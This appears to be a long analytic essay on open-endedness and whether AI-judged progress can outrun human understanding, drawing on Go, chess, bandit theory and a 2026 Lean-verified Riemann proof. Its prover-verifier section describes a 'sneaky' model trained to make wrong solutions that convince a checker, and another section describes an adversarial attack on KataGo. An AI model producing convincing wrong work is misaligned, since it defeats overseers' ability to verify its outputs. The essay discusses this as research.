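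Models sometimes agree with people even about unfamiliar items. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared their judgements of 121 variants of noughts and crosses, most of which nobody had published before. In one, the board is ten squares by ten, four in a row wins, and diagonals don't count. More than 450 people judged, without playing, how likely each side was to win or how much fun the game would be. On the chances of winning, some reasoning models agreed with people nearly as well as one half of the people agreed with the other. GPT-5 came closer than o3 to the mathematically correct answers, with an R² of 0.82 against 0.71 (people had 0.62), but it agreed less with people. On fun, agreement varied from model to model, and more advanced models were not consistently closer to people.

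The closest thing to a test inside an open-ended system is a rerun of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. A user chose favourites from 15 computer-generated images, the program mutated them, and after many rounds the user published a picture for others to continue from. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the users with a model that reads images and text, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran 2,000 sessions at a time. Without intervention, the model published dozens of slight variations on the same few forms. To measure the range of subjects, the researchers had a model caption every picture and calculated how widely the captions differed. The human collection scored 0.730, the model's 0.696, and a collection bred by random choices 0.692.

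Earle and colleagues then gave the model 1,000 personalities to adopt, and the score rose to 0.734, slightly above the human collection's. They had no panel of people to check this result, but they looked at the pictures themselves. Between 10 and 20 per cent were dense, mostly grey patterns that they could not interpret. They compare these patterns to adversarial images, which cause neural networks to give confident but wrong answers.

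## Learnable, better, verified and legible: four different properties

The grey patterns from the Picbreeder rerun could count as progress, since a model kept selecting them, or as a defect, since the researchers could make nothing of them. "Progress judged by an observer" is too loose a phrase to settle the matter, because it runs together four properties that a sequence of artifacts can have:

- The artifacts are *learnable* if the observer predicts later ones better after seeing more of the earlier ones.
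- They are getting *better* if later ones score higher on some stated measure.
- They are *verified* if a checker, which may be a person or a program, accepts each one as correct.
- They are *legible* if people can follow why they work and use the idea elsewhere.

Any of these properties can occur without any other. Each cell of the table gives a sequence that has the property on the left and lacks the one at the top.

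| | Not learnable | Not getting better | Not verified | Not legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learnable** | – | A score that falls by one point every round | Wrong proofs by an author who builds each on the last | The output of a simulated sugar factory, described below |
| **Better** | Late versions of AlphaZero, for an average player | – | Go programs that win more and more games, though nobody has proved their moves correct | Solutions by a model trained only to get the right answer |
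| **Verified** | Correct multiplications of random numbers | The same multiplications | – | A computer-checked proof that nobody has managed to read |
| **Legible** | Unrelated riddles, each clear once someone explains it | A textbook's worked examples, all of one standard | An informal proof that nobody has checked yet | – |

A system can win without being correct, and this matters in practice. Hughes and colleagues mention that an adversarial search found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, and that these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

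### Predicting without understanding

Learnability and legibility are especially easy to confuse. Hughes and colleagues write that once artifacts become too complex for people to understand, the system is no longer learnable to them, and so no longer open-ended. But the formula for learnability compares only prediction errors, and people can often predict things they don't understand.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a ranked feed of political posts, was told nothing about the algorithm behind it, and then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would. This was true even of algorithms that ran on a large language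 model, whose workings nobody could have inferred from the feed. People did little better than chance with some algorithms that only counted certain terms.

The successful participants did understand what the algorithm favoured. The psychology of implicit learning offers a purer case. In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory task, participants choose how many workers to employ in a simulated factory and try to keep production at 9,000 tons. As *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* explains, output depends on the current number of workers, the previous output and a small random error, but nobody tells the participants this. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, reports that people get better at controlling such systems with practice, without a matching improvement in their ability to describe what they are doing. He compares this to native speakers,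 who readily spot a mistake in a sentence but mostly can't state the rule it breaks.

Controlling a factory isn't quite the same as predicting it, although it is hard to hit a target reliably without some expectation of what each choice will do. The participants may also know more than the questions reveal, and *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* acknowledges that some researchers doubt whether implicit learning exists at all. Still, the experiments are good evidence that people can predict a system better than they can explain it. Augusto adds that such knowledge tends to be inflexible. It carries over to a task that looks similar, but performance can collapse when the experimenter changes the task. Someone with this kind of knowledge fails both parts of the test for legibility, since they can't say why the system works or make much use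 of what they know elsewhere.

Researchers in explainable AI often use prediction as a test of understanding. They consider an explanation of a model useful if it helps a person predict what the model will do with new inputs, a property they call simulatability. People are slow and expensive to test, so some researchers have language models make the predictions, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without relying on the explanations. When that happens, an accurate prediction is not evidence that the explanation helped.

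### What makes an artifact legible

Legibility is a matter of degree and depends on who is reading and how long they have. The word also has a narrower meaning in AI research. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a legible solution as one that is clear and easy to check, and measures this by how accurately people with limited time can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

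That is closer to verification than to understanding. A reader can check and agree with every step of a long proof without knowing why the approach worked or when it would work again. Kirchner and colleagues accept that being checkable may not cover everything people want from legibility. They also distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model actually reached its answer, right or wrong.

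An experiment by Kirchner and colleagues shows that a model's solutions can be high in quality without being legible. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions looked unlike human ones, and people pressed for time found them hard to evaluate. The researchers then trained models in a game with three roles: a small "verifier" that learned to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover rewarded for wrong ones that did. Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

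The sneaky prover result is a reason for the definition of legibility to include whether people can apply a solution's method to other problems. People who accept a subtly wrong solution may feel that they have followed it, but the mistake is more likely to become apparent when they have to use the method on a new problem.

The game also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee avoided the tax by using two models. One solves the problem as best it can, and the other translates the solution into a form that a weaker model can check, while keeping the answer. In their tests the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated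 solutions 56.9 per cent, whereas a single model trained for both scored 22.3 per cent. They did not test the translations on people.

### Novel and learnable, but no better

If the observer always expects the last score to repeat, a system whose score falls by one point every round gives the same table of losses as the counting system. It is therefore open-ended to this observer, even though it gets worse forever. Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, doesn't require improvement either. Finzi and colleagues designed it to count structure regardless of its relevance to any particular task.

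Zhu and Van Roy criticise this gap. They argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They propose a definition based on reward and work it out for *bandits*, the simplest setting in which an agent learns by trial and error. In each round the agent picks an action, such as which slot machine to play, and receives a reward, usually with some random noise. The average reward of each action depends on something unknown about the environment, written θ.

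Their central idea is the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ, the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to expect a reward of at least ρ:

B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much the choice of action reflects knowledge of the environment. Suppose one of eight machines, each equally likely, gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. To expect a reward of 1, the agent must know which machine it is, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A blind guess has an expected reward of 1/8, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero.

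Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent by converting its expected reward in each round to its bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first T rounds. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Large rewards alone don't make an environment open-ended. If the agent could name any number and receive it as its reward, it could increase its reward forever without needing to learn anything, so every bit-equivalent would be zero.

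Most of the bandits in textbooks fail this test, for different reasons:

- With a finite number of machines, the agent only ever has to know which one to play. For a thousand machines this takes at most 10 bits. It makes no difference if the agent learns far more than that. If each machine always pays the same random number between 0 and 1, a single play reveals infinitely many decimal places, nearly all of them useless for choosing a machine.
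- With infinitely many machines whose average payouts are independent draws from one distribution, the agent has tried at most T machines after T rounds. Identifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits after a million rounds.
- In a linear bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number d of features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. Noisy rewards let it estimate the same d weights ever more precisely, but the total information grows only like d log T.
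- In a Gaussian process bandit, similar actions usually have similar rewards. The unknown reward function has infinitely many components, but under the standard assumptions they shrink so quickly that noise hides most of them.

The case of infinitely many machines is borderline because the bit-equivalent may keep growing, but too slowly to meet Zhu and Van Roy's definition. Sigaud and colleagues count new goals instead of information, and would accept even logarithmic growth. Neither threshold follows from the ordinary meaning of "open-ended".

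### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy also construct a bandit that passes, which they call insatiable. It has infinitely many components, each with an unknown value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. At each step, the agent chooses a finite set of components and receives the sum of their values, plus noise, as its reward.

Including a component about which the agent knows nothing costs 1 on average. An agent that knows the value θ of a component can include it only when θ is positive. Write θ as Z − 1, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ. The average gain is then

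∫₁^∞ (z − 1) φ(z) dz = φ(1) − P(Z > 1) = 0.2420 − 0.1587 ≈ 0.083.

About 16 per cent of components are worth including, and those are worth a little over 0.5 each on average. An agent that knows m components can therefore expect a reward of 0.083m. It needs to know about 12 components to expect a reward of 1, 120 for a reward of 10, and 1,200 for a reward of 100.

The bit-equivalent can be bounded from both sides. If a component has a 16 per cent chance of being positive, knowing whether it is positive takes 0.63 bits. An agent that checks twelve components for each unit of reward therefore uses about 7.6 bits per unit. A more selective agent, which includes only the roughly 2 per cent of components worth more than 1, gains 0.031 units of reward and uses 0.157 bits per component examined, or about 5 bits per unit of reward. It has to examine about 32 components for each unit, but the bit-equivalent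 counts only information and does not include this extra effort.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent can get by with less than 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, per unit of reward. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) If an action reflects I nats of information and includes x components on average, its expected reward is at most

√(2Ix) − x.

The first term is the most that the information can contribute, and the second is the average penalty of 1 per component. The expression is largest at x = I/2, where it equals I/2. A reward of ρ therefore requires at least 2ρ nats of information. Since the bit-equivalent rises in proportion to the reward, the environment is open-ended if some agent can make its reward grow in proportion to time.

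Without noise, a very simple agent does this. In each round it tries one new component, and it permanently keeps the positive ones. After t rounds, its expected reward in the next round is 0.083t − 1, where the −1 comes from trying another unknown component. The expected reward is negative for about a dozen rounds, then becomes positive and keeps rising.

With noise, the agent can't use Thompson sampling in its standard form. Under that method, an agent draws a random guess for everything it doesn't know and acts as if the guesses were right. Here it would guess that 16 per cent of the endless list was positive and try to include infinitely many components. Restricting it to the first M components makes the action possible, but M yes-or-no choices can never use more than M bits, so a fixed M limits the bit-equivalent. Zhu and Van Roy's agent instead works in periods that double in length,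 and M grows in proportion. They prove that its average bit-equivalent grows linearly, and that no agent can make it grow faster in this bandit.

The environment is still open-ended in a variant with bounded reward, where a logistic function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the bit-equivalent is 2 ln(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2 ln 2 nats, so it rises by 4.6 nats each time the agent adds another nine to its score, for example by going from 0.9 to 0.99. Zhu and Van Roy's definition guarantees that further improvement takes ever more knowledge, but the improvements can become arbitrarily small, as they do for the machine that creeps toward its top speed.

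### Where the observer went

Zhu and Van Roy's definition mentions no observer, and arguably has none. It doesn't require anyone to predict artifacts or find them interesting. The reward comes from the environment, and the bit-equivalent is the least information needed to earn a given reward, so it doesn't depend on any particular agent's memory or speed. An environment qualifies as open-ended if at least one possible agent achieves linear growth, so it can't fail just because one agent's memory filled up.

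One objection is that the observer's choices have moved into the reward function and the probabilities. If the insatiable bandit gave a reward of 1 for every included component regardless of its value, an agent could get any reward without learning anything. The environment would no longer be open-ended, even though its list of components would be the same. Someone therefore has to decide what to reward, just as someone had to choose the loss in Hughes and colleagues' definition.

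The probabilities for θ matter as much. Zhu and Van Roy describe them as the agent designer's uncertainty before the agent begins. If the designer already knew the value of every component, every bit-equivalent would be zero and nothing would be open-ended. This designer would be in much the same position as the oracle who knows perfect play in Go.

The case against is stronger, because changing either choice can reverse the conclusion. The move is still useful where people agree on the reward. In Go, for example, everyone accepts that the point is to win, but few people could say which loss they use when they watch a game. Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits so far, and they leave environments that change over time to later work, so it can't yet be used to decide whether evolution or a laboratory is open-ended.

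It is also harder to agree on a reward for science. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a "verifier gap" with two parts. The standard of success may be clear but slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials, or it may not exist yet. They argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene became important through the theories and experiments they later made possible, not by scoring well on an existing measure. A proof checker can accept a theorem about a new concept without showing whether the concept was worth inventing. A reward fixed in advance may miss the value of a new concept for the same reason that a fixed loss may miss an innovation.

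### Progress after legibility

Once the four properties are distinguished, the claim that AI-judged progress can pass beyond human understanding raises two questions. Can artifacts remain learnable to a model after they stop being legible to people? And can they keep improving by the model's measure after that point?

Changing the notation is an easy way to make a text harder for people to read while keeping it legible to models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models compress documents into a dense mixture of symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. They report that text cut to 27.9 per cent of its length kept 99.5 per cent of its meaning for models. On ten long texts with three questions each, university students answered less accurately from the compressed version than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro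 remained highly accurate. But a model that can answer questions about such a text can presumably also write it out in English, so the obstacle for people is the notation rather than the ideas.

An artifact should therefore count as illegible only if competent people still can't follow why it works or use the idea elsewhere after being given time and the best explanation anyone can supply. Kim and Lee's translator shows that a separate model can supply a more checkable version after the fact, but only for school problems whose answers people already know. An artifact that nobody has explained yet is a weaker case of illegibility than one that resists explanation, and it may take years to tell which is which.

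A claim of learnability needs a stated loss and a model that keeps learning. A claim of improvement needs a stated measure, preferably with a check that the model can't influence.

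## Whether AI-judged progress can outrun human understanding

Hughes and colleagues expect a superhuman AI, with its larger memory, to go on judging itself open-ended after people have stopped, and they conclude that human observers must come first where safety is at stake. A more general argument, which doesn't depend on memory alone, leads to the same place:

1. An AI observer can keep learning from a sequence of artifacts after people no longer can.
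2. The system selects the artifacts that this observer finds novel and learnable.
3. Nothing in the selection rewards artifacts for being legible to people.
4. Therefore, from some point on, the system is open-ended to the model and not to people.

The argument is incomplete, because a selection process that ignores people can still produce artifacts they can learn from. Similarly, a gardener who picks tomatoes by weight will still pick mostly red ones. The conclusion follows only if people run out of artifacts they can learn from while the model can still find others.

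The conclusion is also about prediction, so it doesn't settle the worry about understanding. If people learned to predict an AI's discoveries without being able to explain them, as in the sugar factory, the system would stay open-ended to those people even though its progress had outrun their understanding.

### Whether people would stop learning

No single person has to keep up with an open-ended system, because people divide the work and condense the results. A small calculation shows how much condensing can do. Suppose the latest artifact always takes a newcomer a year to learn, but whenever another one arrives, teachers find a way to cut the time for every older one by a tenth. Learning everything then takes

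1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … years,

which never exceeds 10, however long the sequence becomes. But if no artifact can shrink below a week, then every 52 new ones eventually add a year to the syllabus, and it outgrows a human life. Specialisation can postpone that day, although an artifact that draws on twenty specialities may have no competent reader.

The board game Go gives some evidence of this sharing. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games, in which a program similar to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero increasingly chose the same moves as the players over time. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public. One hypothesis is that players copy the program's solutions and pass them on. That would spread a discovery quickly, though a player can copy a move without knowing why it is good.

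The physicist David Deutsch gives a more radical reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. Notebooks and computers can make up for limited memory or speed. If he is right, no artifact is permanently beyond human understanding, and the only limits are time and effort.

Even so, people could fall behind forever. Suppose a system produces 12 ideas a year and people can master 4. After ten years there are 120 ideas, of which people have mastered 40. They will reach idea number 120 in year 30, when there will be 360. In general, idea number n appears after n/12 years and people master it after n/4 years, so the delay is

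n/4 − n/12 = n/6 years.

People eventually understand every idea, as Deutsch would predict, but the delay has no upper limit. The definition of open-endedness doesn't account for this delay because it is based on the number of artifacts rather than years, so these people could find the system open-ended indefinitely. But if someone has to decide in year 10 whether to rely on idea number 120, it doesn't help to know that people will understand it 20 years later.

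A reader who follows an explanation line by line, using a notebook to keep track of what they forget, may also be checking it without understanding it.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that AI models could speed up human learning, because they can now explain their actions in English. To close the gap in the example above, an AI tutor would have to triple people's pace of learning, and the gap would reopen if the same advances in AI also made the system faster.

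The tutor's explanations must also be correct. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model that comments on Go positions as a human expert would. The model sometimes misuses Go terms, and the researchers found it difficult to judge whether its comments were correct, which would be harder still for a learner. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an automatic explainer would itself have to be a universal explainer to keep pace with an open-ended AI whose products grew ever more complex. They therefore apply Deutsch's term to the machine rather than to its human readers.

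### Whether the artifacts would become foreign to people

The premise about selection describes a possible design better than existing systems. OMNI picks tasks by the agent's progress and a language model's assessment of them, and AlphaZero's training favours whatever wins. A system that did select for a model's judgements could also exploit the model's errors. People might then fail to understand its artifacts because there was nothing in them to understand, which may be the case with the grey patterns from the Picbreeder rerun. Board games avoid this confusion because the rules determine who has won.

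One objection to the premise about legibility is that models trained on human data pick up human tastes. Hughes and colleagues assume this when they recommend foundation models as proxy observers, but they don't test it. Models also agree with people less reliably on unfamiliar items. Human training data may therefore keep a system close to people at first but have less influence later, when it would matter most.

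AlphaZero provides a better objection, because it learned chess entirely from games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for human concepts in its neural network, using simple statistical models that try to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. It found many, although nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded human-like play. Some ideas are apparently useful to any strong player, so selecting for strength alone can make a system partly legible to humans.

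But two players can share a concept and use it differently. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaZero's choices with those of chess grandmasters. AlphaZero gave less weight to the value of its pieces and more to space and active positions, and it switched readily from one side of the board to the other. People who are ahead tend to simplify the position and finish quickly, because they tire and make mistakes. AlphaZero, whose training has no penalty for long games, sometimes chose a slow win. Schut and colleagues suspect that playing without regard for time may lead to concepts that people find hard to learn. If so, the differences arise partly from human concerns that nobody built into the training, much as the argument predicts.

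### What professional Go players learned

Board games are a favorable setting for human observers. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented the game. If programs outrun human understanding even in board games, they could presumably do so in fields where people lack this advantage.

The programs certainly had more to discover after people could no longer beat them. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo won 3–0 against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, who remarked that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat this version 89–11 a few months later. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, at 5,185. No human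 has exceeded 3,900. With a difference of 1,285 points, the usual formula gives a human rated 3,900 an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(1285/400)) ≈ 1/1,600,

or about one win in 1,600 games.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied how professional Go players responded. They collected 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move in every position, then scored each human move by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. A move that didn't lower the chance of winning scored 100, and a move that lowered it by two percentage points scored 98.

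The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after the first superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game, and found that this "novel move" began to come earlier in the game. The table shows the quality of novel moves implied by their regression. The figures are in percentage points relative to other moves before 2016, and are adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game.

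| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| The game's novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Breaking new ground used to cost a professional about 0.6 points compared with other moves. Afterwards it cost only about 0.1.

Players might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. Quality rose even among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a player could have memorised a good move from a different program. But quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has left all recorded sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Memory alone can't easily explain these results. It remains uncertain whether greater novelty caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

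*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that help show what the programs contributed. In one, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise. In the other, the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

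*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar burst and levelling-off in a different measure, the "tension" of a position, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once. The paper calculates tension from a network of stone groups and disputed areas, with stronger links where the fate of one depends more on the fate of another. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008 as the first capable Go programs appeared, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo.

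Professionals still play with slightly less tension than superhuman programs. Cerioli and colleagues think this is probably because human memory and attention are limited, so players settle their weak groups early to keep the position manageable. In balanced positions, people's error rates climb steadily through the late middlegame, while the programs' rates seem to stay low. The memory and attention explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Tension also isn't a measure of skill, because beginners' games have the most.

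Professionals learned a good deal from the programs fairly quickly, but their learning then slowed while most of the gap in strength remained. The slowdown may mean that people stop learning before the machine does, but there are other possible explanations. The opening may offer only a limited number of useful lessons. Professionals also compete against each other, and may study only as much as they need to win. To test learnability, researchers would have to ask players to predict the moves of successive versions of a program, and check whether studying the earlier versions helped.

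### Thirteen chess concepts

In a more direct experiment, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked, and to teach it to them. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. They looked for each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity.

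Before moving, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity at each step t, which is a vector z_t⁺ for the preferred line and z_t⁻ for a rejected one. They then looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t.

The inequalities require the feature that v represents to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the rejected ones. Since ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, minimising it sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. Because v = 0 satisfies every inequality, some further condition has to exclude it. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequalities to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

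To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Their method produced many candidate concepts, which had to pass two filters.

The first was teachability. For each concept, Schut and colleagues gathered other positions in which v distinguished the preferred line from the rejected ones. As the student, they chose the most recent of AlphaZero's earlier versions that agreed with the full version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the full version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

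The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each v from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried.

Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

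| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses that add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below 0.32, so the gain is significant at about the 2 per cent level at best. A sign test, which counts only whether the score on each concept rose or fell, gives a two-sided p of 0.11. Nearly half of the total gain came from one grandmaster.

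Another possible explanation is that the grandmasters learned to look for strange moves in general rather than anything about a particular concept. Schut and colleagues compared a concept's examples with random positions when they taught the machine students, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They raise this possibility themselves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The scoring could also have understated what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure.

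In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the square where most players would have put the bishop in the first place. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The grandmasters called such ideas "clever" but "not natural".

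The other concept, described in the 2023 version, involves giving up material in return for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before any teaching, but missed some of the follow-up. In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster considered the right move but rejected it because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues think this concept may be inherently difficult, or may just require more examples. The grandmasters had limited time to study, so the experiment can't show whether people are unable to learn the concept or just need longer.

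The scores also measure prediction more directly than understanding. Grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggest that they understood many of its plans. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that some puzzles for the same concept have no obvious common feature.

The experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filters. Choosing a student removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Most of that 97.6 per cent presumably dropped out because no earlier version of AlphaZero was weak enough at those concepts to serve as a student, so the figure does not measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody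 can learn. The main text gives no separate count of concepts that a suitable student tried and failed to learn.

An earlier AlphaZero is also an odd substitute for a human pupil, because it has the same kind of network as its teacher. It may learn things no person could and miss things a grandmaster would see at once. The experiment shows that people can learn some of the machine's chess knowledge, but it leaves open how much Schut and colleagues discarded as unteachable and how much their method missed by searching only for simple directions in the network.

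### Strong programs with large blind spots

A program can be far stronger than any person and still miss something that an amateur would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

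It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo observes its own games and learns to predict who will win. Wang and colleagues found that, for most of the game, its loss on these predictions was higher in games that the attacker won than in games KataGo played against itself. A low loss on the system's own sequence is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts the winner from positions that the sequence rarely or never reaches. Hughes and colleagues cite this result when they warn that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage". A self-play system can meet both criteria and still leave large parts of the game unexplored.

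KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win reliably. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which again examined 4,096 continuations per move. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

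Although a machine discovered this strategy, people can learn it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. Others have since used the strategy against several different programs. People who had no hope of beating KataGo at ordinary Go could see that it was about to lose while its own estimate still showed it winning.

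## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that machines check and people cannot yet read

A superhuman Go program can be wrong about who is winning until one move before it loses. Mathematics has a safeguard that Go lacks, because a separate program can check every step of a proof. A proof that passes this check contains something to understand, even if people fail to understand it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof only as computer code.

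### How Lean checked the proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language for proofs that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), its users have been building a shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, since 2017. A proof in Lean must spell out every definition, earlier result and step. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules, which are the same whatever the theorem is about and whether the proof is deep or tedious.

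The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this is why the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers and in 1859 conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part ½. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved, is the same statement about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

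Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), reported it as a claim. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published shortly before in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

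- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Could a bug in the kernel have let a false proof through? Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof.

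Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Huxiu reports that Claude wrote con-leche, which would be a worry if the verdict depended on it alone. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, ran a separate check with a kernel called nanoda. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

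### Seventeen million lines
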